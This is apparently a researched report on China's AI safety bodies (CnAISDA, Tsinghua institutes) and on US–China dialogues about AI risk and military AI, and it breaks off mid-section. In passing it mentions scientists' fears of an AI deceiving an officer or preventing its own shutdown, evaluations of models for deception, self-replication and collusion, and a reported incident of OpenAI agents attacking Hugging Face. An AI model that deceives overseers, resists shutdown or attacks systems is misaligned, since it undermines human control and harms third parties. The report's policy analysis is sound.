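| China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) | Research and service body under MIIT | Industrial policy and coordination |

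CCID's inclusion is surprising because it had played little part in international talks on AI. It coordinates more than 20 organisations, including the semiconductor industry association, and does work for the military industry. Singer and colleagues suggest it may provide administrative support, or represent the interests of industrial development among members more concerned with safety.

BAAI's membership causes a practical problem. In March 2025, a month after the launch, the United States put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts trade and technology transfer. The listing does not forbid conversation, but it is unclear whether comparing ways of testing AI models would count as technology transfer, so American researchers may well avoid such exchanges.

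When CnAISDA launched, its website listed ten experts without their roles and named no director. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a later article in AI Frontiers by the three Carnegie researchers, describes Yao and Xue as leaders, along with Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Wei Kai of CAICT, Xu Wei of IIIS and Zeng Yi. Fu Ying was CnAISDA's main public spokesperson, although the website did not mention her when the Carnegie study appeared.

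The founders gave Zeng, their best-known competitor, a place among the experts, and his institute at the Academy of Sciences joined. Beijing-AISI, which he had built to compete with them, is not a member, and neither is the similarly named group in Shanghai.

CnAISDA's tie to the government is less clear. Fu wrote that it was "established with government support", and I-AIIG used much the same words. In July 2025, Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, confirmed this at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. According to the newsletter's *Special Edition*, he was the first official to do so publicly.

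Singer and colleagues had suggested a month earlier that the NDRC might be the sponsor. Huo's speech makes this more likely, but "support" could mean money, instructions or just permission. It matters which part of the government supports CnAISDA because the NDRC's main concern is economic growth, whereas the Cyberspace Administration, which may also influence AI policy, regulates what people may see online.

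### Why the Chinese name puts development first

The full Chinese name is *Zhongguo rengong zhineng fazhan yu anquan yanjiu wangluo*, or "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The official English name, China AI Safety and Development Association, puts "safety" before "development", omits "research" and replaces "network" with "association".

Development and *anquan* often appear together in Chinese politics because balancing the two is one of Xi Jinping's main themes. China's 2023 regulation on generative AI also gives them equal weight. A body devoted to safety alone would have sounded odd in Beijing and might have looked like an obstacle to growth, but foreign safety institutes were looking for a counterpart that worked on safety. Singer and colleagues infer that the founders ordered the words to suit each audience. They suspect that the founders chose "association" to avoid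 confusion with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

This is probably right about the order, but the founders were not very consistent. I-AIIG used both orders in the same English report on the launch, with "Development and Safety" in the headline and "Safety and Development" near the end. Fu called it a "network" in her English article that week. The English name seems to have been unsettled at the launch.

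### The six proposals

At the launch CnAISDA shared a document in English and Chinese, which Singer and colleagues reprint. It contains six proposals for international cooperation:

- **Governance.** The UN should be the central place for consultations, while safety institutes hold talks on common risks and share good practice. Countries should know about the most advanced systems and be able to stop dangerous models from spreading.
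- **Misuse.** Countries should work together against disinformation and keep terrorists, extremists and organised criminals from using AI.
- **Severe risks.** Scientists and governments should agree on risks and red lines, and set "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. They should also invest more in safety research.
- **Transparency.** Research institutes, companies and governments should share information on standards, regulation and technical work.
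- **Technical safeguards.** Governments should support international research networks and expert panels on AI risk, and exchange tools.
- **Capacity.** Leading AI countries should help others with infrastructure, platforms for safety testing and policy advice.

The thresholds are the most specific idea in the document. Developers or governments would set them in advance. A model might reach one, for example, by completing half the steps of a simulated cyberattack without help. CnAISDA did not propose any levels, say who would measure them, or say what should happen when a model reached one.

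The Chinese version has no word for "threshold". It calls only for "early warning" (*yujing*) about such systems, which a government could provide by issuing an alert when it became worried. Yao, Xue and Fu had signed the Venice statement on early-warning thresholds five months earlier, so the English wording may well come from that statement.

Other differences are smaller. The English text mentions the manipulation of public opinion, while the Chinese mentions only making and spreading false information. Both versions have the expert panels identify and assess risks, but only the Chinese has them test AI systems. A foreign institute that read only the English version would miss this offer to cooperate on testing, the work it knew best.

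### Compared with the British institute

Britain created its institute as a new government organisation, with £50 million a year (about $68 million) and more than 100 full-time staff. As of June 2025, Singer and colleagues could not identify any separate staff, research teams or budget at CnAISDA. Its website was only in English, which is unusual for a Chinese organisation that hopes to influence people at home.

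The British institute tests models for dangerous abilities. It might check whether a model can help a beginner carry out a cyberattack or provide biological knowledge that someone could use as a weapon. It also researches safety cases, which the Venice signatories wanted developers to submit. CnAISDA did none of this itself, although its founders wanted it to advise the government as well as speak for China abroad.

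China copied the structure of the newer institutes for CnAISDA, but CnAISDA's concerns are closer to those of the oldest ones, such as Britain's. When France and India announced their institutes in January 2025, neither mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to control, whereas CnAISDA included catastrophic and existential risks in its first document.

China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes has no testers, but it is still useful because it gives foreign officials a single point of contact. Before February 2025, a British official who wanted to discuss frontier risks with China had to guess which of several groups to call. The body has no test results of its own to exchange, so it has to ask a member institution for them.

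### What has changed since mid-2025

CnAISDA's first major public event after Paris was a three-hour session at the World AI Conference on 26 July 2025. It was the conference's first main session devoted explicitly to safety. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, which tests models and advises the government, warned there that people could misuse advanced AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

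At the session, CAICT released revised safety commitments for companies. The new version no longer mentioned AI agents or robots, according to the *Special Edition*. Five companies joined the original 17, but AI Frontiers reports that DeepSeek was missing from the second round. CnAISDA gave the commitments more prominence, though CAICT collected them and gathered examples of how companies carry them out.

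That week two Tsinghua institutes, CISS and I-AIIG, co-hosted a workshop with Carnegie, two Oxford groups and Concordia AI on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. The subject came directly from the Paris document, but CnAISDA was not a host. Its members often seem to find it easier to act under their own names.

After the conference, the Carnegie researchers still found no dedicated staff or budget at CnAISDA. In July 2026, I-AIIG described CnAISDA as a "collaborative network" and a "platform", and named the same eight institutions as its founders. I-AIIG didn't mention CnAISDA having any staff or money of its own, so the basic design has probably stayed the same.

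CnAISDA organised another meeting at the World AI Conference on 18 July 2026, a closed-door workshop on frontier AI and critical infrastructure. Three of the four co-hosts were Tsinghua institutes: I-AIIG, IIIS and CISS. More than 70 people came, including members of conference delegations from Britain, the United States, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and India, and science officials from foreign embassies. They discussed how countries could recognise each other's safety standards and what role safety institutes should play.

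I-AIIG names no foreign safety institute among the participants and reports no agreement on joint tests. A guest from a British delegation does not necessarily work for the British institute. The workshop shows that CnAISDA can bring foreign officials and researchers together when they are already in Shanghai, but it is not evidence of regular cooperation between institutes.

I-AIIG also wrote that CnAISDA would "continue to advance research on frontier AI safety evaluation" and promote standards. These tasks go beyond representing China abroad, but so far the known testing has taken place inside the member institutions.

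The Shanghai AI Laboratory has published the most detailed example. In July 2025 it released a risk management framework with Concordia AI, and a technical report on whether 18 large models showed signs of having crossed red lines or early warning levels. The report covered areas including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception, self-replication and collusion between systems. The researchers used Inspect, the British institute's testing software, which should make it easier for British testers to repeat their work. The laboratory thus began to define the kind of threshold that CnAISDA had only proposed in Paris.

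CAICT tests models as a service to industry. In 2026 it invited Chinese companies to register their models for evaluations in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publish results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Careful companies can use this to show that their models passed, but it does less to expose a dangerous model, because the developer can choose not to register it.

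### The competitor that stayed in business

Zeng continued to work on his own institute, Beijing-AISI, after CnAISDA launched. In February 2026, *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presented a framework for evaluating frontier risks. Zeng is one of its 21 authors, 20 of whom list Beijing-AISI as an affiliation. Eighteen also list a laboratory at the Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, which is a CnAISDA member. Beijing-AISI's separation from the network is therefore mainly formal, since many of its researchers also work for a member institute.

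Zeng also co-led a larger project with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2026. Its many contributors include Xue Lan, Zhang Ya-Qin and Wei Kai of CAICT, so the two sides worked on the same text despite any rivalry in 2024. By then Zeng's listed posts were at Renmin University and Beijing-AISI, neither of which is on CnAISDA's published list of members.

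The project compared how well 24 countries were prepared for frontier AI risks, using public information up to the end of August 2026. Most did relatively well on institutions and organisation but worse on technical safety, evaluation and checking compliance. Fewer than 30 percent had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. CnAISDA fits the general pattern that a country can set up an institution faster than it can learn to test AI models. The project also recommended setting capability thresholds before deployment, which CnAISDA had proposed in Paris 21 months earlier.

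### Tsinghua's own tests and the Qingzhi hub

Tsinghua has begun to do technical evaluation itself, mainly through IIIS. At the July 2026 workshop, Yao spoke about his team's benchmarks and automated evaluation, and his colleague Xu Wei also gave a talk on benchmarking. Xue spoke about assessing countries' AI capabilities, and Xu Jia of the Shanghai AI Laboratory introduced a "maturity model" for AI safety. Maturity models usually grade how well developed an organisation's procedures are, so they complement tests of the AI itself.

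I-AIIG's account of the workshop doesn't name the models Yao's team tested, describe the team's methods or give any scores. The talks are evidence that Tsinghua is building tests, but they don't show how good the tests are or what the results were.

Automated evaluation means using software, often another AI model, to do some of the work of human testers. One program may write thousands of dangerous requests, a second sends them to the model under test, and a third judges the answers. The tests are easy to repeat whenever a developer changes the model. But the judging model may misread an answer or share the weaknesses of the model it is judging, so researchers normally check a sample of its verdicts against those of human experts. Yao's team would have to publish these comparisons, the tasks and the scoring rules to make its results reproducible in the way he has called for.

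Some of the three risks Yao named at the workshop are harder to test in this way than others. For misuse, a tester can check whether a model gives useful help with an attack. Testing for long-horizon loss of control requires putting an agent in a simulated workplace for hours or days and looking for harmful steps among thousands of harmless ones. Automation would help most with this risk. Cognitive erosion happens to people, so researchers would have to follow users over time to measure it, and testing the model alone would not be enough.

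Within days of the workshop, Tsinghua also opened the Qingzhi AI Security Hub (*Qingzhi rengong zhineng anquan shuniu*). The university announced on 21 July 2026 that the launch ceremony had taken place together with an international academic symposium on AI safety. The name could equally be translated as "Safety Hub", and the symposium suggests that the founders had safety in the international sense at least partly in mind. The hub's exact relation to CnAISDA is unconfirmed, as is whether it will test frontier models. If it does, and hires people for the purpose, Tsinghua could offer foreign institutes a testing staff to work with, as well as contact details for CnAISDA.

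## What have they done in exchanges with the United States?

CISS had been discussing the use of AI in war with Americans for four years before the first IDAIS meeting. Tsinghua's scholars have since spoken on Capitol Hill and published proposals for the official talks between the US and Chinese governments.

### The dialogue between CISS and Brookings

Fu Ying started the dialogue with John Allen, then president of Brookings and a former commander of US forces in Afghanistan. The two teams met in Beijing on 23 October 2019 and in Munich in February 2020, according to CISS, and held the next two rounds online. *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020) describes the first three rounds as day-long discussions of AI-enabled military systems. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropy, helped to fund the series. Berggruen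 later co-hosted the scientists' meeting in Venice.

The American participants include several former officials. Colin Kahl, who was under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration, said at a public Brookings event (2025) that he had headed the US delegation for the past couple of years. Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman, who both worked in government before joining the dialogue, have taken part for seven years. In June 2026, Edelman and Xiao Qian of CISS presented the dialogue together at a UN conference in Geneva.

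*Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* (Xiao and Zhu, 2024) explains how the meetings work. The two institutions agree on the topics, format and participants. They held two rounds a year even when relations between their governments were at their worst, and chose third countries for in-person meetings. They invited official observers and sent summary reports to their governments. The observers bring the series close to Track 1.5, although both institutions call it Track II.

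In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Edelman says governments have a practical reason to tolerate such talks, because experts can explore where policies might overlap while governments keep "total deniability". He adds that officials rarely have time for long studies of their own. Hass warns that progress is uneven and that some meetings seem to achieve nothing.

The teams had few real cases of military AI to discuss, so they invented scenarios involving lethal and non-lethal autonomous weapons, autonomous technology in space and the deep ocean, and large models that support battlefield decisions. A scenario presumably lets a retired general explain, without revealing his own army's capabilities, when he would want a phone call from the other side.

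The teams also found that they used the same words differently. For example, one country might call a weapon autonomous once it can choose its own target, while the other might use the word only if nobody can recall the weapon. Both could then agree to ban autonomous weapons and still build most of what they had planned. A working group on terminology reached "consensus on 25 terms", according to Xiao and Zhu, but the teams still disagreed about how to distinguish autonomy from intelligence.

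At their ninth meeting, in Munich in February 2024, the teams discussed the first six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality". According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, they compared the definitions that agencies of the two governments had published and did not look for a shared one. Brookings later called the results "parallel glossaries". The teams probably agreed on what each side means by a term. "Consensus" may be too strong a word for that, but it is still useful to a negotiator.

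They agreed that AI-enabled weapons should operate under appropriate human oversight and comply with the laws of war, including the duties to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid disproportionate harm. They also agreed that people must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Members of both delegations later co-wrote Brookings' *Steps Toward AI Governance in the Military Domain*.

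Human control is also a theme of IDAIS, but the scientists there worry about a system that deceives an officer or prevents him from switching it off. The CISS–Brookings teams mainly ask which decisions an army may hand to a machine. Even without deception, an officer who has two minutes to check a computer's warning may approve a strike on the wrong target. Rules about who must approve a strike help with that problem, but they do little about the scientists' concern if the system controls what the officer sees.

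Sun Chenghao, a CISS fellow, has criticised this kind of dialogue for having too few scientists. In *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, Xu and Sun (2024) write that most participants in Track II talks on AI come from foreign policy and the military, which can narrow the discussion to geopolitics. They wanted more researchers and company experts, partly because they expected these participants to discuss testing instead of existential risk "with an alarmist attitude". Andrew Yao is a scientist, but he does discuss existential risk.

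The topics have become more similar since then. In Geneva, Edelman said both countries were concerned about non-state actors using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The London signatories had the same concern in April.

### Xue Lan on Capitol Hill

On 30 April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders convened and chaired a public meeting on Capitol Hill about international cooperation and existential risks from AI. Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, the head of Beijing-AISI, spoke there with Max Tegmark and David Krueger, an assistant professor at the University of Montreal. I-AIIG published a transcript of Xue's exchange with Sanders.

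Sanders asked whether the world had come together against the threat from AI as it had over nuclear war and pandemics. Xue said it had tried, but not enough. He repeated his point about slow rules and added that people struggle to foresee the risks. Geopolitics also makes it hard for the leading AI countries to design safeguards together.

The senator then asked what China was doing to regulate AI. Xue described a government that acts quickly, accepts that its rules will have gaps and fixes them later. He said officials and companies should stop playing "cat and mouse" and work together, and that the state should avoid heavy punishment where a nudge may work, except when there is clear danger to the public. He conceded that the system had weaknesses but did not name any.

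This approach makes sense for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, because a regulator can correct the rule after the first complaints. It is less reassuring about loss of control, where there may be no chance to fix a gap in the rules afterwards. Xue's exception for clear danger might cover this, but only if someone recognises the danger in time.

Sanders also reminded Xue that he had once called geopolitical rivalry "the big elephant in the room". Xue replied that people should drop the "inaccurate narrative" of an AI race between the two countries, since a disruptive innovation could put companies from elsewhere in the lead. This argument is weak because there would still be a race, just with more competitors. He argued more convincingly that if one country is not safe, nobody is, so the two could work together on safety standards, safety technology and emergency protocols. He also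 wanted them to help poorer countries gain access to AI.

I-AIIG reports no reaction from American critics or supporters of the meeting, and in the transcript Sanders doesn't challenge Xue's account of Chinese regulation. Some members of Congress share the concern. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, calling in November for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. But President Trump opposes regulation that might "stifle" the technology. Sanders gave Xue a public platform in Washington but no access to the administration, which conducts the talks with China.

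### The official talks

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China at Biden's National Security Council, says that Chinese officials were unenthusiastic at first, partly because they resented American export controls. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, he recalls that they became willing to talk when they saw little downside and realised that other countries expected the two powers to lead.

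American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to discuss their concerns and domestic approaches to AI risk. Hass has called the meeting "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda. They didn't meet again under Biden.

The Trump administration at first dismissed AI safety. Gewirtz thinks it changed its mind because of Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that showed unprecedented cyberattack capabilities in April 2026. When Trump visited Beijing the next month, he and Xi agreed to resume talks.

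Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held the first session in September, during trade negotiations in New York, according to a Chinese commerce ministry statement published by the financial news site Wallstreetcn. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the ministry expected the follow-up work to stay within the trade mechanism. The same two officials therefore discuss both tariffs and AI safety, and either government could try to trade concessions on one for concessions on the other. The arrangement may also make CISS's contacts less useful, because they are mostly in foreign and defence policy.

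During Xi's state visit to the United States later that week, he and Trump agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). It said that both leaders had agreed to use that term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Xinhua still wrote "artificial intelligence", although CISS and Brookings had spent seven years comparing glossaries.

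In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology consultant Paul Triolo says that for the channel to work, each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then need a threshold for notifying each other, and probably technical staff to run the channel. He suggests that one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

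On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release. He was realistic about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This is close to what the CISS and Brookings teams had agreed on human oversight of weapons, although many others have proposed the same thing. VOA reported that the understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks. The understanding also does not specify how much a person must do to count as "involved".

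The governments then scheduled the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper. It is unconfirmed whether the meeting took place or who attended. No Tsinghua scholar is documented as taking part in any of the official sessions.

### What CISS scholars proposed

Xiao Qian published the most detailed proposals on 31 August 2026, in an article for *Foreign Policy*. She criticised both governments. She wrote that the United States wanted to discuss shared risks while treating Chinese AI as a strategic threat, and that China had not published a clear agenda, so Americans were largely setting the terms of the discussion.

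She divided the possible subjects into misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions of advanced systems, and systemic effects on society, following the *International AI Safety Report*. She thought misuse offered the best chance of early results, and suggested that the two governments:

- agree on confidence-building measures to reduce AI-enabled cyber incidents that affect critical infrastructure;
- identify categories of infrastructure that deserve protection;
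- explore voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities.

Confidence-building measures, such as giving notice or sharing information, make an accident less likely to look like an attack. A negative list names what a country promises not to do and leaves everything else open. It might rule out using AI agents to disable hospitals or water supplies. Diplomats could agree on a few such items without settling what counts as acceptable spying, which the two governments are unlikely to agree on.

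Xiao put the negative list under misuse by non-state actors, but criminals and terrorists won't follow a voluntary list, so it could restrain only governments. In that respect her proposal goes further than the London statement, which focuses on non-state actors. Compliance would be hard to check because a government can deny an attack or leave it to a criminal group, and investigators may need months to establish who was responsible. A list would still give the victim an agreed standard to appeal to.

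To address malfunctions, Xiao proposed a joint technical working group that would meet regularly to compare ways of testing models, classifying risks and reporting incidents. Matt Sheehan of Carnegie, who had low expectations of a grand bargain, also recommended working-level talks on testing. He said that Chinese laboratories did far less voluntary testing for frontier risks than American ones, so the United States had an interest in helping them improve.

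Xiao considered systemic effects the least sensitive subject and suggested starting with employment, education and the protection of children. Agreement on these topics might create goodwill but would do little about the dangers that led the governments to resume talks.

Her strongest argument connects the military dialogue with the scientists' fears. If an AI system malfunctions and attacks a foreign network, the victim may mistake the accident for a deliberate attack and have little time to check. One company's loss of control could so start a conflict between two states. She proposed that the relevant agencies begin by naming emergency contact points, which could later grow into a fuller crisis mechanism. She also wanted regular channels between experts and officials, because the experts who understand such failures mostly work in companies and universities, while officials have the authority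 to respond.

Xiao cited as an example the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. An open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, reportedly helped to contain the attack. The defenders could use the model without asking the Chinese government, so the case supports Fu Ying's argument for open models at least as well as Xiao's argument for official contact.

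Two of her colleagues made similar suggestions during Xi's visit in September. Sun Chenghao proposed that the governments name responsible departments, decide which incidents require notification and bring officials and technical experts together regularly. Zhou Bo, another CISS researcher, wanted clear conditions for using a crisis channel, according to China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026). The leaders agreed on an incident channel within days, but their officials had probably prepared it before these comments appeared. Triolo says the channel still needs the details that Sun and Zhou asked for.

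### Restrictions and the case for them

American restrictions affect which technology Chinese institutions can buy and whom they can easily work with. The Entity List already complicates cooperation with BAAI, a member of CnAISDA. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power.

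Xiao had listed other measures in August, including import restrictions on advanced Chinese humanoid robots and possible security reviews of Chinese AI models. Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI dialogue, had also floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies after a dispute over whether they had "distilled" American models. Distilling means training a model on the answers of a stronger one to copy some of its abilities.

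The security case for the restrictions rests on the fact that the same chips and skills serve both civilian and hostile purposes. Bessent said that an American technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks. On this view, selling China better chips would increase the threat that the two governments are meeting to discuss. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, says China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation.

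This argument also applies to safety research, since the details of a cyberattack test can help an attacker. Sheehan acknowledges the problem, but after talking to specialists he concluded that the two sides could share fairly general information about how they test. Such an exchange would leave out the test tasks, which are most useful to an attacker but which another laboratory would need to repeat the test.

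Some Americans with experience of export controls want more contact for security reasons. Jeannette Chu, a former senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, called dialogue a matter of "self-preservation". She argues that it shows Americans what China is doing in AI and where it is vulnerable, which they would need to know to exploit its weaknesses (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but Chinese scientists would probably not welcome it as a reason for inviting them.

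Chinese researchers may already be wary. Xiao writes that they and their American colleagues have fewer and fewer opportunities to meet. She argues that people should not have to fear that joining an honest technical discussion will cause trouble with future travel. She recommends meeting online or in third countries, as CISS and Brookings have done for years. Xue's proposal for "safe zones" in international research has the same purpose.

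The scholars ask for little in response to the restrictions. In her article, Xiao asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue, and to stop treating every development in AI as a move in a strategic contest. She doesn't demand an end to export controls or answer the worry that safety research can help an attacker. The Commerce Department's timing in November was what she had warned against. The summit still took place, and both sides promised more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. New restrictions evidently don't always stop the leaders from talking, but they may do more damage to exchanges between laboratories, because researchers have less protection than a president if the politics turn against them.

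Xiao also records that the mistrust is mutual. A Chinese national database of software flaws listed what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. An American official could cite this as proof that China, too, puts security before openness.

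## Why did Tsinghua become China's main academic contact on AI safety?

In unofficial talks, it is fair to call Tsinghua China's main academic contact on AI safety. The university runs the dialogue with Brookings and has supplied more IDAIS signatories than any other Chinese institution. Foreign safety institutes also write to Tsinghua when they want to reach CnAISDA.

The description of Tsinghua as China's main academic contact fits less well elsewhere. The list of organisations at the Bletchley summit includes the Chinese Academy of Sciences but not Tsinghua. None of the four Chinese experts appointed to the UN's two AI bodies is known to have worked mainly at Tsinghua. Foreigners have also found other partners for technical work. According to Singer and colleagues, Singapore worked with BAAI on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

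Tsinghua doesn't always lead academic work on frontier risk either. On 20 March 2026 more than 50 experts discussed the outline of the World Internet Conference's frontier AI report at a symposium in Beijing. Zeng Yi chaired it, and Xue Lan attended as an adviser. The OECD, UNESCO, Peking University and CAICT also sent people. A foreign scholar in that project could treat Tsinghua as one contributor among many.

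Singer and colleagues attribute Tsinghua's central place in CnAISDA to its scientific strength, its government links and its long history of contact with foreigners. Other Chinese institutions have some of the same advantages, so a good explanation must also account for why they play a smaller part in the dialogues.

### An American beginning

Tsinghua began as a school that prepared Chinese students to study in America. In 1900 foreign armies put down the Boxer uprising, a violent movement against foreigners in China, and their governments demanded about $333 million in compensation. *The American Remission of the Boxer Indemnity* (1972), a study based on both countries' diplomatic records, argues that the US secretary of state deliberately inflated the American share to $25 million, twice the real claims. China's minister in Washington spent three years persuading the Roosevelt administration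 to return the surplus.

Chinese officials wanted to spend the money in Manchuria, but the American minister in Beijing feared they would squander it and pressed successfully for it to be spent on education. China used the nearly $11 million it got back to send students to the United States and to open the school.

Lessons at Tsinghua began on 29 April 1911 in an imperial garden on the outskirts of Beijing. Pupils spent the first four of their eight years on basic English and American culture, according to The China Project's *Out of the Boxer Indemnities, a world-class university* (2022). In *Idealism and Pragmatism*, Zhao calls the scholarship scheme the beginning of America's educational diplomacy with China, because American politicians designed nearly all of it.

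Chinese nationalists resented the school's purpose, and after two decades of argument they turned it into a Chinese university. But it kept its American ties. In the 1930s and 1940s it sent graduates to the United States for further study and hired them when they returned, according to *Red-over-Expert Power Structure*, a chapter from a history of China's engineers.

This past could help the AI dialogues, because a university with many foreign-trained teachers, courses in English and long-standing contacts abroad is easy for a foreign organiser to work with. But the history has a large gap, since the Communist government reorganised Tsinghua on the Soviet model in 1952, and China and the United States had no full diplomatic relations until 1979. Most of the ties that matter for AI are much newer than Tsinghua itself.

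Schwarzman College is the most international of them. Stephen Schwarzman, an American financier, founded its scholarship programme in 2013. Just over 5,800 people, a record, applied for the class of 2026–27, whose members come from 83 universities. The programme's network includes over 1,500 people from 107 countries. Some will presumably work in ministries and think tanks and may write to Xue, their former dean, when they need a Chinese expert, but no AI safety dialogue is known to have started that way.

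American roots alone don't explain Tsinghua's lead. Peking University occupies the old campus of Yenching University, which American missionaries helped to found, yet it provided only two IDAIS signatures at the first four meetings, compared with Tsinghua's 18.

The university's history also does little to explain why well-connected people work there today. In *Move over Harvard and MIT* (Fore, 2025), Jun Liu, a former Harvard professor who joined Tsinghua in 2025, says that capital and government support attract AI talent. In July 2026 Omar Yaghi, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, left Berkeley to lead a new Tsinghua institute on AI and chemistry, according to The Wire China (2026). A rich university could make such appointments without historical ties to the United States.

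### Access to the government

Foreign organisers of a dialogue presumably want Chinese participants who can pass ideas on to officials, and Tsinghua is unusually well placed to provide them. On 13 October 2026 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Party's top leadership body, discussed AI development and governance with the advisory board of Tsinghua's business school. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026) reports that he invited the board to support WAICO. Apple's Tim Cook chairs the board, which has existed since October 2000. Xi Jinping also studied at Tsinghua, and Bloomberg's *Xi's School Fuels China AI Boom With More Patents Than Harvard* (2025) calls it his school.

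This is good evidence that China's leaders use Tsinghua to meet influential foreigners, but weaker evidence about AI safety. The board consists of business executives, deans and scholars, and Xinhua doesn't mention Yao or Xue being at the meeting.

Closeness to the government was probably not the deciding factor, since it would have put CAICT ahead of any university. CAICT belongs to the industry ministry's network and published an AI security framework in 2018, as DigiChina notes, two years before Tsinghua approved I-AIIG. But CAICT staff first signed an IDAIS statement at the fourth meeting, in 2025.

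CAICT may be too close to the government. Track II talks work because participants can say things that their governments haven't approved, and a ministry researcher may have less freedom to do so than a professor. On this view, the best partner is close to the government but not part of it. Tsinghua fits that description well, but so does Peking University.

### Scientific standing

Scientists are more likely to listen to a warning from someone whose work they respect, so a university that is strong in AI should attract invitations to AI safety dialogues. Tsinghua is very strong by most measures. Its researchers filed 4,986 patents on AI and machine learning between 2005 and 2024, more than 900 of them in 2024. Fore reports that Tsinghua files more AI patents each year than MIT, Stanford, Princeton and Harvard together, and that it has produced more of the 100 most-cited AI papers than any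 other school.

Patents are a poor measure of influence, though, and American institutions still hold many of the most important ones. Within China, Tencent and Baidu lead most fields of AI patenting. Stanford SCCEI's *China Leads the World in AI Patents, but Still Learns More from America* names Tsinghua and Zhejiang University among the leaders in a few fields, such as hardware and computer vision.

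Tsinghua's lead over its neighbours in the rankings is also smaller than its reputation suggests. CSRankings compares universities by the papers they publish at leading computer science venues. Ngo (2026) reports in *China's Tsinghua University named world's best for AI* that Tsinghua came first for AI, ahead of Peking University and Carnegie Mellon. Eight days earlier, Peking University had claimed first place in AI in *PKU Dominates in Artificial Intelligence in the 2026 CSRankings* (2026). Both claims may be correct if they cover different branches of AI or different dates.

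Tsinghua ranks behind other Chinese institutions in science as a whole. The Nature Index academic rankings place Zhejiang University first in the world and Tsinghua third, according to Shi Huang's *China's Zhejiang University tops Harvard in Nature Index world academic rankings* (2026). The Chinese Academy of Sciences leads the same index among all research institutions, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's top contributor to high-quality research* (2026). Across China, researchers' share of the 100 most-cited AI papers grew from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*.

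Institutional prestige doesn't explain Tsinghua's role well, because it would also predict a role about as large for Peking University and a large one for Zhejiang, and neither university has such a role. Personal prestige explains more. Yao was the only Chinese Turing Award winner who could be invited to join Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, which may be the simplest reason why IDAIS has a Tsinghua convener. His award doesn't explain the involvement of Fu, who is not a scientist, or why Xue signed more statements than most Chinese computer scientists did.

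### Companies founded by staff and graduates

Tsinghua also has close ties to the companies that build Chinese AI. The Wire China calls it "the institution behind Zhipu AI" and many other start-ups. Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, and the three founders of the face-recognition company Megvii studied at Tsinghua. A foreign scientist who wants Chinese developers to hear a proposal might reasonably start with their former professors at Tsinghua.

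Zhipu's conduct fits this idea. In May 2024 Zhipu, whose chief scientist was Tsinghua's Tang Jie, was the only Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. Developers who signed promised to set risk thresholds and act when a model reached them. But there is no evidence that colleagues at Tsinghua persuaded the company to sign. AI Frontiers also reported in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments.

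Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, studied at Zhejiang University, so a safety proposal that reaches only companies with Tsinghua founders would miss one of China's most important developers. Liang also hardly needs Tsinghua to reach the government, since he met Xi and Premier Li Qiang after his company's success in January 2025.

### Institutes that already existed

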